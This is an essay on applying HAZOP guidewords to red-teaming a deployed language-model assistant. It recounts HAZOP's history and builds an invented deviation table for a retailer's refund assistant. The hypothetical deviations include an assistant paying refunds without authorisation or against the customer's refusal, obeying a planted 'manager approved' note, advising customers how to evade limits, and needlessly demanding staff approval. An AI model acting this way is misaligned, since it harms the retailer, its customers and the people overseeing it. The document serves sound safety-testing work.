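# HAZOP guidewords as a method for red-teaming deployed AI models

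## What is a HAZOP, and how does red-teaming an AI model differ from it?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method from the chemical industry for looking for dangers in a design. A small team with different jobs goes through the design one part at a time. At each part, the team's leader uses words from a short fixed list, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to ask how that part could depart from its intended behaviour. In red-teaming, people probe a system as an adversary would, to find out what makes it fail. Large technology companies use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots. In open-ended red-teaming, the testers choose what to look for and how.

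Nobody seems to have directly tested whether applying HAZOP's fixed list of guidewords part by part finds more kinds of AI failure than letting testers follow their instincts. In such a test, one group would work through the list, another would test as it liked, and someone would count the different failures each group found. The existing evidence is indirect, and weighing it takes some knowledge of what a HAZOP team does.

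### Origins

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British company. In 1963, a team of three there spent four months going through the plans for a plant that would make phenol, meeting on three days of each week. Ken Gee, a production manager, had the idea of applying "critical examination" to the plant, according to *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of ICI's longtime safety adviser. ICI used that technique to question management decisions by asking what else could be done. The team later asked instead what could happen that they did not intend, and this shift from alternatives to deviations was most of what was new in the method. The review turned up many hazards and operating problems that the designers would otherwise have missed, and Kletz regarded it as the first recognisable HAZOP.

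Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, gives different dates, tracing the method's origins to 1964 and its first full test to 1968, on a boiler plant. He says ICI developed it because the company was building much bigger plants than before, and some of them did not work. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of start-up. These were commercial failures rather than explosions, which probably helps explain why "operability" appears alongside "hazard" in the name.

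Outsiders could first take courses in HAZOP in 1974. The first course came just after the Flixborough disaster, an explosion at a British chemical plant, and was fully booked, according to the Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016). A trade association published a guide in 1977. Offshore oil and gas companies adopted the method in the late 1970s. The food and water industries followed, though the UK Ministry of Defence notes that those two industries used it more for contamination than for explosions.

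HAZOP now has an international standard, IEC 61882, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the 2001 edition. Its worked examples extend well beyond chemicals to a train protection system, an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding a horn in a railway yard. The method already applies to more than physical equipment, since the IEC allows a "part" of a system to be a step in a procedure or even a clause in a contract, and counts data and software among the materials that a part can handle.

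### The procedure

A HAZOP starts from drawings. For a chemical plant, the main one is the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and sensors and how they connect. The team divides the drawing into nodes, or its leader does so in advance. A node is a part of the system small enough that someone can state its purpose, such as a length of pipe, a pump or a tank. Choosing the size takes judgement, because the team cannot keep the whole of a node in mind if it is too big, and repeats the same discussion if nodes are too small.

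The designer then explains what the node is for and how it should behave, which is called the design intent. The IEC defines it as a range of behaviour, so if the designer has allowed for flows between 8 and 12 cubic metres an hour, a flow of 11 is not a deviation.

Next the team picks a parameter, a property of the node that could vary, such as flow, pressure, temperature or level. The leader combines it with a guideword to name a deviation. For example, "more" and "flow" give "more flow". The seven common guidewords below follow the NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), an Australian government manual, and *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, teaching slides by the Norwegian engineers Haugen and Rausand.

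| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | None of the design intent happens | No flow when there should be some |
| More | An amount is too high | Higher temperature than the design allows |
| Less | An amount is too low | Lower pressure than normal |
| As well as | The intended thing happens, and something else with it | Impurities travel along with the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Only part of the system shuts down |
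| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Liquid flows backwards after a shutdown |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | Liquid gets into a gas pipe |

"More" and "less" refer to quantity. "As well as" and "part of" refer to content and take more thought to apply. "Other than" is close to a catch-all. Many teams add words for timing and order, such as "early", "late", "before" and "after", especially when they study a sequence of steps rather than a steady flow.

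Many pairs of guideword and parameter are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature". Crawley complains that some leaders in the 1980s still read out every guideword against every parameter, and that teams grew so used to this that they objected when a leader sensibly left a pair out. He recommends drawing up a grid of the useful pairs beforehand. His grid for oil drilling has 15 parameters and seven columns of guidewords, and only 39 of the 105 cells hold a firm entry.

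For each remaining deviation, the team asks whether it can happen, what would cause it, how it would affect people, the surroundings and production, and whether the operator would notice. They also ask what safeguards already exist to prevent the deviation or limit the harm. Unless the safeguards seem adequate, the team records an action and names the person who must carry it out. The NSW Department of Planning warns teams against trying to solve problems on the spot, because the meeting is for finding them and a hard one can take up the afternoon. The team then moves on to the next guideword, parameter and node, and someone colours in each pipe on the drawing when it is finished.

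For most deviations, the team decides from experience whether they are likely and serious enough to matter. Engineers may later calculate the frequency or consequences of the worst ones.

### One pipe from start to finish

The NSW Department of Planning gives the invented example of a small refinery that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. The first node is the feed pipe, which carries dirty kerosene from a holding tank to a distillation column, where heat separates the kerosene from the dirt. The design intent is that a control valve holds the flow into the column at a set rate.

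The team takes flow as its parameter and "more" as its guideword (written as "high" in the worksheet). More flow is credible because a fault in the flow controller could let too much through the valve. The liquid in the column would then rise and its temperature would fall. The column's heater, the reboiler, would make up for the lost heat until it reached its limit. After that, the liquid would keep rising and flood one of the connecting pipes, and the column would stop working. The team finds no safeguard against this, so it recommends a high-flow alarm on the feed pipe and gives the job to the instrument engineer. The alarm should be independent of the controller, since otherwise the same fault could disable it.

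A jammed valve or a failed feed pump could cause "less flow", and the column would run hot, but the reboiler and its controls can handle that. The worksheet entry is therefore "Not a problem", with no action listed. The entry for "no flow" is the same.

A flooded column costs money but hurts nobody. In the same study, the team also identifies a possible explosion hazard. When the column cools after a shutdown, it could suck in air through a vent, and at the next start-up that air could form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour. The team refers the problem for further analysis outside the meeting, and the analysts conclude that the operators should keep nitrogen bleeding into the system whenever it is shut down.

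The example's worksheet lists a failed feed pump as a cause of low flow, but the refinery it describes has no feed pump, because the kerosene runs into the column by gravity. This mistake is harmless in an illustration, but in a real study it would mean that the team's understanding of the plant did not match the design documents, which everything in a HAZOP depends on.

### People and hours

A HAZOP team usually has five to eight people. The facilitator, called the chairperson in older texts, leads the sessions, chooses the guidewords and keeps the discussion moving. The facilitator should know the method well and be independent of the team that designed the system. A recorder writes down what the others decide. The designer explains how the node should work and how a deviation might occur. An operator, or someone else who will work with the plant, knows how people really use it. Specialists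 in instruments, electrics or chemistry join when their expertise is needed for a node. The NSW Department of Planning also says that at least one member must have the authority to agree to expensive changes.

A HAZOP takes a lot of time. The original phenol study took roughly fifty days of meetings, and a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, needs about 40 meetings. *The Good, and Bad, carrying out retrospective HAZOP studies* (Younes, 2016) gives figures for a gas terminal and three offshore installations in the North Sea. Each of the four studies took between 53 and 90 days of meetings and covered between 70 and 372 nodes. The team covered about four nodes a day at the terminal, but little more than one a day on one of the platforms. Every meeting required at least five people, so the terminal study took about 450 person-days, not counting visiting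 specialists, preparation or follow-up.

The work is also dull, and practitioners disagree about how long a session should last. Haugen and Rausand limit sessions to two hours, the NSW Department of Planning suggests half a day, and the teams Younes describes sat for six or seven hours with breaks. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can hit a team in less than five minutes, and he advises stopping when it does, even halfway through a node.

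### What the words are for

ICI's engineers already had checklists when they took up HAZOP, but they saw a flaw in them. ICI's *Safety Newsletter No.96* explained to staff in February 1977 that people using a checklist do not spot the hazards missing from it, so the list grows until nobody wants to use it. The guideword list avoids this by prompting questions instead of listing hazards. In the newsletter's example, "more" prompts the question "Could there be more flow than normal?", followed by questions about what could cause the extra flow, what it would lead to and how to prevent it.

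This is what practitioners mean when they describe the method as stimulating the imagination. The IEC calls the deviations "triggering devices" because they set people thinking about how each one could happen. The facilitator supplies the question, and the team has to answer it from its own knowledge and experience. For "no flow", Haugen and Rausand list causes including a blockage, a burst pipe, a large leak, a wrongly fitted valve and a section shut off by mistake. A good facilitator helps by making the question concrete. Crawley criticises leaders who just repeat "no, flow" to their teams, and would rather they ask what would happen if a particular pump tripped or valve closed, and then what else could stop the flow.

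Crawley also describes a case that shows the effect at its best. One of two water tanks on an offshore platform had collapsed, and the investigators had rejected every explanation they tested. They then ran a HAZOP on the drawings, and at one of the guidewords a team member slowly began to reason aloud about the slope of a vent pipe. This led to the correct explanation, which was that liquid could collect in the pipe and seal it, allowing a vacuum to form and the tank to cave in. Crawley doubts that an ordinary HAZOP would have caught the problem before the accident, because this team already knew that a tank had collapsed.

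Another tank in the same ICI newsletter shows how the method can miss a hazard. The tank's vent could cope with a pump drawing out 30 cubic metres an hour. Someone connected a pump that could draw 65, nobody checked the vent, and the tank was sucked in. "More flow" is the right question here, but according to the newsletter, the operators were amazed to learn that a three-inch vent was too small. A team made up only of those operators might have asked the question, seen no difficulty and gone on to the next guideword.

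Some claims about guidewords are too strong. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, credits them with "complete coverage of all possible problems". Rushton, Gowers and colleagues make a more careful and convincing claim in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. They find a high level of completeness in the deviations that a team considers, but finding the hazards then depends on the skill of the team and its leader. The team may still miss a cause or consequence of a deviation it is considering.

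The same chain of events often comes up under more than one guideword, so a team that misses it once may get what Rushton and colleagues call "two bites of the cherry". Crawley suggests using probability to work out how much this helps. If each attempt has a chance S of success and F of failure, the possible outcomes of two attempts are S² + 2FS + F², and the team misses the problem only in the last case. With even odds at each attempt, that happens one time in four rather than one in two. This calculation assumes that the two attempts are independent, and for a single team they often won't be. The operators who did not know about the vent would not have known about it the second time either. Repetition is also one of the reasons the sessions are tedious.

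### Red-teaming

The term "red-teaming" comes from military exercises, in which a red team plays the enemy. Computer security specialists borrowed it for authorised attacks on their own side's systems, and AI developers borrowed it from them. To find out what it means in practice for language models, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking such models in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The group ranged from research scientists at large companies to someone who worked in inventory at a cannabis farm. They had no agreed name for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, four called it red-teaming, and other answers included alchemy and spellcasting.

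Inie and colleagues drew five features from the interviews. Testers look for the model's limits, act without malice, work by hand, build on each other's discoveries, and, like alchemists, try things without much theory of why they work. One participant compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete". The third feature reflects the researchers' choice of subject, since they set aside existing programs that attack models automatically. The interviews date from the first weeks of public chatbots, so they are better evidence of what testers do when left to themselves than of how companies organise red-teaming now.

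Red-teaming can be open-ended and still have a goal. Inie and colleagues report a consensus among people who define red-teaming that it requires a target goal, and some would therefore call open-ended red-teaming a contradiction. But a goal can be as loose as "make it misbehave", which can leave testers free to decide which kind of failure to try for, in which part of the system, by what means and for how long. A guideword study would remove that freedom, or at least limit it.

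HAZOP and red-teaming have similar aims. One of the 28 participants in the study by Inie and colleagues described red-teaming as getting a model to do something that its creators did not want, which a chemical engineer would call a deviation from design intent. But a HAZOP team has the intent stated for every node first, while a tester at a chat window can work from a general sense of what the model's makers would dislike. A HAZOP team also has its categories before it begins, whereas Inie and colleagues sorted their participants' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques afterwards, based on what people had happened to try.

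### A review on paper and a test on a live system

The biggest difference is that a HAZOP team examines a description of a system, whereas red-teamers examine the running system.

This holds even for a plant that has been running for years. The four North Sea studies all examined such plants, so they are the closest match to an AI model already in use. The teams could look at photographs or take a virtual walk through a platform, and at the terminal they could go and see the equipment. But in the study itself they discussed drawings and did not operate the equipment to see what would happen. Younes reports that the drawings needed many corrections.

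A HAZOP produces a table of scenarios, each with a cause, a consequence, the existing safeguards and perhaps an action, whereas red-teaming a chatbot produces transcripts of what the tester typed and what the model answered. Each row of the HAZOP table is a judgement that something could happen, and it may be mistaken. A transcript of a failure shows that the failure can happen, but on its own it gives little idea of the cause, how often ordinary users would encounter it, or which safeguard should have stopped it.

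HAZOP and red-teaming each suit the field they came from. Engineers don't flood a column or collapse a tank to find out whether it can happen, whereas trying another prompt on a chatbot costs almost nothing. Engineers can also work out from a drawing and some physics roughly what too much flow will do, but nobody can work out from a diagram of a language model how it will answer a strange request. This is probably the most serious reason to doubt that HAZOP will carry over to language models, and it favours live testing.

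Studying a design on paper has some advantages over testing the running system. Some safeguards act so rarely that watching the system teaches very little about them. Rushton and colleagues note that some fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not be enough to show that a plant's emergency shutdown devices are adequate, while a team going through the drawings might see the flaw. A few weeks of unsuccessful attacks on an AI model seem to be similarly weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate. A HAZOP team also considers failures that no attacker causes, such as a stuck valve or an operator's mistake. A customer-service model that pays an honest customer's refund twice has failed without being attacked, and a tester who is thinking like an attacker could easily miss this.

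A team could combine HAZOP with red-teaming by first listing deviations on paper, then having testers try to produce each one on the live model.

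## How would guidewords be applied to a deployed language model?

In a chemical plant, a HAZOP team gets its nodes, parameters and design intent from the drawings and the designer. A diagram of a chatbot's software may show the model as a single box, so the team must define most of these itself. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists HAZOP among more than 100 strategies that builders of language-model systems could borrow from other fields, but mentions it only briefly and does not try it on a model. Nobody seems to have published a full guideword study of a deployed language model. But engineers have adapted the method to software, robots and machine learning, and some of their choices also apply to language models.

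### Nodes and guidewords outside the chemical plant

The standard guidewords do not fit every system. According to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), HAZOP does not seem to work for automated vehicles without changes, because the standard has no guidewords for what such a vehicle does. SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, follows data between functions much as the original follows liquid between vessels. One of its guidewords is "value", for data that arrives with the wrong value. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) extends "value" to physical output, so that it also covers a robot using too much force.

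The most useful precedent for a language model is probably HAZOP-UML, which Guiochet (2016) sets out in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*. UML, the Unified Modeling Language, is a standard set of software engineering diagrams. Guiochet takes his nodes from three of them. A use case gives the conditions that must hold before, during and after a task. A sequence diagram shows the messages between a person and the robot. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

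Guiochet applies guidewords to five properties of each message: its place in the order of messages, its timing, its sender and receiver, any condition on sending it, and its arguments, which are the values it carries. For Guiochet, "more" applied to an argument means a value higher than intended, and "other than" applied to the receiver means a message sent to the wrong place. Both definitions could be used unchanged to study refunds, which a language model issues by sending a payment system a message with the amount and the account as arguments.

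He reports on three projects: a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, and two mobile robots with arms that work alongside people in factories. The walker's standing-up task requires the robot to be in front of the patient. Applying the guideword "no" to that condition produces a scenario in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. One trained analyst did most of the work on each robot in less than half a month, and experts then checked the results. The three studies found 16, 21 and 28 hazards.

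For the walker, a safety analyst and the robot's experts had also drawn up a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler method, in a workshop. The guideword study found every hazard from that workshop and added others, such as the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency. This is encouraging, but Guiochet attributes much of it to the diagrams, which set out every scenario of use. A workshop with the same diagrams and no guidewords might also have found more hazards.

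*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to machine learning. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-recognition model to find its dock. The paper analyses the vehicle at three levels: the whole system, the process of building the model, and the model's internals. The 11 example nodes include data transmission at the top level, labelling of training data at the middle level and feature extraction at the bottom. The paper keeps many of the original guidewords, sometimes with a new meaning ("less" becomes a smaller amount of data), and adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" and "perturbed", which is for data that an attacker has tampered with.

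In the study, applying "no action" at the top level produced a scenario in which the vehicle gets no sensor data, does nothing and drifts off course in the current. One level down, "wrong label" produced one in which the model recognises objects badly. The study shows that guidewords can produce plausible entries for a machine-learning system, but it did not compare the method with any other, so it provides little evidence about whether other methods would miss those entries. "Wrong" also looks like a poor guideword because it doesn't specify the direction of the error, as "more" and "reverse" do.

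A business that rents a language model over the internet can apply guidewords only at the top level. It cannot inspect the training data or the model's layers, so it has to treat the model as one component and place the HAZOP nodes around it.

Guidewords can also apply to things that have no physical quantity. *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) describes a family of methods called X-HAZOP. One of them, CHAZOP, applies guidewords to the parts of a story, such as plot, character and point of view. Eleven people tried it on each other's fiction in two workshops, and most of them thought it helped their creativity. The other, EHAZOP, looks for ethical hazards. Five people applied it to the functions and characteristics of Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. They identified loss of privacy and addiction to the robot under "more", and deception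 and loss of trust under "opposite". They also found two hazards missing from the usual lists: erosion of the user's confidence, and a change in what an activity means to someone once a robot is involved.

The group ran out of time before finishing the guidewords. Its members believed they would have missed several of the hazards without the method, but this is only their impression, because no second group worked without guidewords. They also said the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part. The most important change in EHAZOP is that its guidewords describe deviations from what the robot's user expects, regardless of what the designer intended.

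### Finding a design intent

A general-purpose language model will attempt almost anything that someone types, unlike a pipe, which has a set flow, or Guiochet's walker, which has a written list of tasks. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for household robots. Traditional hazard analysis works through a finite list of functions, but a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has an "effectively infinite functional space". The *ARGOS* program therefore breaks each instruction into things with known properties. It breaks "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing" into a child who may move suddenly and a liquid that can spill, then derives the hazard that an emergency stop to avoid the child could spill the soup and scald the child. This method turned 48 starting scenarios into 365 hazardous ones. However, it still relies on safety standards and a list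 of the robot's capabilities to define what the robot *should* do.

As Qi and colleagues note, HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only from a deviation from the intended design. Guidewords such as "more" and "reverse" therefore can't be applied unless someone has stated that intent. Several existing documents could provide such a statement.

A team could apply the guidewords to the operator's instructions, the text that a business writes for the model to read before every conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well models serve simulated customers, includes a full set of instructions for a shop assistant. The assistant must identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. Before it changes anything, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. Refunds for returned goods go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer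 already has. The assistant passes a customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request itself. These instructions are simpler than a real shop's, but they cover most of what a team would need to know about who gets a refund and on whose authority.

Instructions leave things out, though. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements across three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that each stated only some of the requirements and measured how often the models met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement almost every time. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather, and a refund policy consists largely of such requirements.

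Writing down every requirement did not solve the problem, because the models followed each one less well as the list grew, with a drop of up to 19%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably cope better with long instructions, but the people who write the instructions can still forget things. Yang and colleagues also recommend leaving out requirements that a model already meets by default, and one of their methods made prompts 43% shorter. That may help a model behave well, but it means that a well-tuned set of instructions can deliberately omit some of what the business wants, so a HAZOP team should keep its own full list of requirements.

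The model's developer may also have published rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. These are broader than any shop's instructions, but they can be unclear in hard cases. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on over 300,000 generated scenarios that force a choice between two values. It found contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and too little detail to tell a good answer from a better one. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often. Rules that contradict each other cannot serve as a design intent, because whatever the model does will deviate from one of them.

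*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) raises a different concern, that published rules describe intended behaviour and outsiders do not know which version shaped which model. OpenAI itself says that its deployed models may diverge from the Model Spec. This seems less serious for a guideword study, because plants also diverge from their drawings and the study is partly meant to find out where. The greater weakness of a developer's rules is that they are too general. They might require a model to be honest with customers, but they cannot specify whether a particular shop refunds delivery fees.

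That leaves the purpose of the product. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft's red team, make this the first lesson in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The same model could help someone write fiction or summarise patients' records, and mistakes matter much more in the second job. The team therefore starts from the harm a product could do where it is used and works backwards to how that harm might come about. Purpose helps in deciding what to study and how much to worry, but it is too vague to settle individual cells in a table. The purpose "help customers with their orders", for example, leaves open who should receive a refund.

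None of these is enough alone, but a team can combine them into a usable statement of intent. The team would start with the product's purpose and write down what each node should do, with help from the people who handled refunds before the assistant did. The operator's instructions would be the first draft, and the developer's rules would set the outer limits. The user's expectations, borrowed from EHAZOP, matter most for what the assistant tells people. A customer who reads "your refund is on its way" will expect money, even if the designer meant something else.

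Writing down the intent could expose faults before anybody applies a guideword. For example, an instruction to "issue refunds up to 100 dollars" could mean 100 dollars per refund, per order, per customer or per day. A model that applied a different limit from the one the finance department meant could lose the shop a lot of money without breaking any written rule.

Even a careful team will specify the intent much more fully for some nodes than for others. It can define a refund almost completely. For a reply, it can set bounds, such as requiring the facts to match the shop's records, but it cannot list every acceptable answer to every question. Guidewords should therefore work better on a language model's actions than on its replies.

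### A retailer's assistant in six nodes

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. The nodes, intents and parameters below are illustrative.

| Node | Design intent | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User message | The customer's whole request reaches the model, which never treats it as an order from the retailer | Sender, content, length, language |
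| Retrieval of records | The assistant fetches the latest record of this customer's order and nobody else's | Customer, order, details, date |
| Reply | What the assistant tells the customer agrees with the records and with what it has done | Facts, promises, personal data, tone |
| Refund action | The assistant pays back what the retailer owes, within its limit | Amount, recipient, authorisation, timing |
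| Memory | The assistant keeps what it needs to serve this customer next time | Content, owner, source, age |
| Handover to staff | Cases beyond the assistant's powers reach the right person, with a summary | Trigger, destination, summary, waiting time |

With seven guidewords for each parameter, the full study has 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 cells, of which 28 belong to the refund node.

The refund node needs a more exact intent than one line can give. The assistant refunds the price paid for a returned item to the customer's original payment method. Before doing so, it verifies the customer's identity, checks that the warehouse has logged the return, and gets the customer's clear agreement to the amount. It then issues the refund once, in the same conversation. The $100 limit applies to the total refunded on an order, and the assistant refers anything above it to staff.

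The next table applies the guidewords to that intent. It is also an invented example, so its entries don't come from a real HAZOP session or from a real assistant's failures.

| Guideword | Amount | Recipient | Authorisation | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | The assistant leaves the amount blank and the payment software refunds the whole order | The customer's card has expired, so the money reaches nobody | The assistant pays without making any of the checks | The assistant promises a refund and never sends it |
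| More | Refunds on one order add up to more than 100 dollars | Dropped: same as "as well as" | The assistant insists on staff approval for a 40-dollar refund | The refund goes out days after the customer agreed to it |
| Less | The assistant takes off a discount twice and pays too little | Dropped: fewer than one recipient is "no" | Dropped: same as "part of" | The refund goes out before the warehouse logs the return |
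| As well as | The refund includes a delivery fee that the retailer does not owe | A card and a gift card both receive the full amount | The assistant takes a yes to the refund as a yes to cancelling another order | The refund goes out on time, and again an hour later |
| Part of | The customer returned two items and gets money for one | The customer paid with a card and a gift card, and only the card's share comes back | The assistant checks the customer's identity but not the return | Dropped: a single payment has no parts in time |
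| Reverse | The assistant charges the customer | Dropped: same as charging the customer | The customer says no and the assistant pays anyway | The assistant pays first and asks for the customer's yes afterwards |
| Other than | The assistant refunds the price of a different item | The money goes to another customer's card | The assistant relies on a note in the order claiming that a manager approved the refund | The refund goes out in a later conversation about something else |

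Roughly half of these deviations leave the customer worse off, rather than the shop. A few entries are forced, as always happens with this method. For example, it is hard to imagine how a refund would slip into a later conversation about something else. The team would need only a minute to dismiss that entry, and considering it would at least draw attention to what the assistant remembers.

### Dropping cells

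Five of the 28 cells have been removed. Two make no sense; for example, "part of" can't apply to the timing of a single payment. The other three repeat a neighbouring cell, though a cautious facilitator might keep a few of these as a second chance to spot problems missed the first time.

Either way, it helps to write the reason in the cell. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that makes this compulsory for STPA, a newer kind of hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions. A conventional program creates one slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. A language model then has to fill each slot with an unsafe action or explain why the combination does not apply. Because the program creates the slots, the model cannot skip one unnoticed. A human team with a spreadsheet could follow the same rule.

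The refund node keeps 23 of its 28 cells. At that rate, the whole study would keep about 138 of its 168, but the refund node is unusually easy to specify, so the total would probably be lower. Crawley's grid for oil drilling kept 39 of 105 cells, and at that rate the retailer would keep about 62.

Guiochet gives counts for the messages in his three robot projects. An interpreted deviation is one to which the analyst could give a meaning.

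| Project | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Led to a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First factory robot (2006–2009) | 1,397 | 589 (42%) | 274 (20%) |
| Robotic walker (2009–2013) | 676 | 163 (24%) | 85 (13%) |
| Second factory robot (2011–2015) | 2,196 | 87 (4%) | 36 (2%) |

Guiochet considers the three projects about equally complex, but each had a different analyst, so the spread from 42% to 4% may reflect differences between the analysts as much as between the robots. Promising the retailer any particular number would therefore be rash.

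In the first factory project, the analyst could also discard some pairs entirely. "Less often than intended" had no meaning for any message, because the diagrams did not specify how often to send one. "As well as" yielded only 2 interpretations out of 71 when applied to the values that messages carried, while "other than" yielded 98 out of 112. But in the retailer's table, "as well as" gives a sensible entry in every column. A list of useful pairs from one kind of system is therefore a poor guide to another, and the retailer would have to draw up its own.

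For each remaining cell, the team asks the usual questions about causes, consequences and safeguards. With a language model, one of the most useful questions is whether ordinary software enforces the rule or the model has to follow it unaided. The shop that Yao and colleagues built has both kinds of rule. The software returns an error if the assistant names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it doesn't check whether the customer said yes.

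The team would also apply the guideword "more" to the refund amount, to consider how the model could refund too much. The retailer's payment software might block any single refund over 100 dollars but still allow refunds of 70 and 60 dollars on the same order. The team would record this as a deviation with an inadequate safeguard, and might ask the software engineer to apply the limit to the total refunded on each order.

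There is some evidence that "amount" is a good column to start with. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on tasks that included customer service for a simulated airline. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

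### From a deviation to a live test

Testers have to turn each of these 23 entries into a situation and run it to find out whether the assistant behaves as described.

Car engineers already separate describing attacks from programming the tests. In *SaSeVAL* (2021), a team rates a car's functions against a list of failure words that includes "no", "more", "less", "too early" and "too late", then describes possible attacks in prose. Test engineers turn the descriptions into runnable tests once they know the equipment. If no test covers a threat, the test engineer has to consider adding one or writing down why the threat does not apply. The same split would suit the retailer, since the people who understand refunds may not be able to program a test.

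The tester writes a situation in which the deviation could occur. For example, if the deviation is that refunds on one order exceed 100 dollars, the situation could be that a customer has returned a 70-dollar kettle and a 60-dollar lamp from the same order, and the warehouse has logged both. The customer asks for a refund on the kettle and gets it, then asks about the lamp. The assistant should pass the second refund to staff, because it would bring the total to 130 dollars.

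This situation is a good test because the shop's rule conflicts with common sense. The customer is honest and the shop owes the money, so a helpful assistant will be inclined to pay. If common sense gave the right answer, the test would not show whether the assistant follows the shop's rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the shop's written policy, the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, fell only from 61% to 57%. They suggest that the model had relied largely on common sense.

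The test should run on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money. Yao and colleagues show one way to build it. Their shop has 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and a second language model plays the customer from a brief that the assistant cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct outcome. This comparison is fast and needs no human judge, but it can miss failures of authorisation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can process a return without asking the customer first and still leave the database in the correct state. Somebody therefore has to check the transcripts as well for that column of the table.

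The testers should vary the wording of the request. Rabanser and colleagues gave their models five rewordings of each task and found that many still did better or worse depending on the phrasing, with only modest improvement in the newest. The customer in the test might ask politely, complain about the delay, or write in another language. The testers could also change the circumstances, for instance by having the customer ask about the lamp the next day, but they should record that as a separate test. If the assistant overpays only on the second day, the fault is probably in its memory rather than in how it understands the request.

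Some entries need a technical fault instead. To test for a second payment an hour later, the testers could have the payment service send the money but report a timeout, then see whether the assistant tries again. Rabanser and colleagues introduced timeouts and similar faults at random, and most of the models they tested handled them well, though the researchers note that these were only a sample of the faults that occur in practice.

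Each test needs to be run repeatedly because the same words can produce different behaviour each time. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where possible, and still found low consistency in all 15 models. A single correct handover of the lamp refund is therefore weak evidence that the model will hand it over correctly next time.

Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that the assistant gets a task right in all of *k* attempts. If it succeeds in *c* runs out of *n*, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For an assistant that handles the lamp correctly in nine runs out of ten, the estimate for five attempts is 126/252, which gives the retailer only an even chance of serving five such customers without a mistake. In 2024,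 GPT-4o succeeded at more than 60% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

The team would add unexpected test results to the table. Suppose the assistant correctly refuses to refund the lamp but suggests that the customer start a new chat. In the new chat it has no memory of the kettle, and it grants the refund. Nobody predicted this when filling in the refund node. The team would add one entry at the memory node, where "no" content now has a concrete meaning, and another at the reply node for advice that helps customers get around the retailer's limit. Each entry would need its own tests. The guidewords would have led to the original test, but the team would have discovered the problem by watching the live model.

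The retailer should keep the tests and rerun them whenever someone edits the instructions or the developer updates the model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 and found that updates sometimes made behaviour worse, especially when the prompt didn't state a requirement. One small update to GPT-4o made it 14% less likely to mention customer support when the prompt didn't tell it to. A deviation that the testers failed to produce in fifty runs could start appearing every day after such an update, even if the retailer's instructions hadn't changed.

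## What would count as better coverage?

Nobody has a full list of the ways the retailer's assistant can fail, which would be the ideal standard for judging whether a guideword team or a group of open-ended testers covered more. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that developers may be unable to anticipate or observe every failure before release, because an AI system can go about a task in so many ways. Every measure of coverage is therefore a substitute for that list, and different measures can favour different groups.

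Even counting the failures that one group found is hard. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, studied fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to other software until it crashes. After removing duplicates by a common method, they had 57,142 supposedly unique crashes in one program. Nine of the program's later repairs fixed them all. Likewise, a tester who gets the assistant to overpay with fifty different phrasings may have found fifty separate failures or only one.

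### Reliability, validity and coverage

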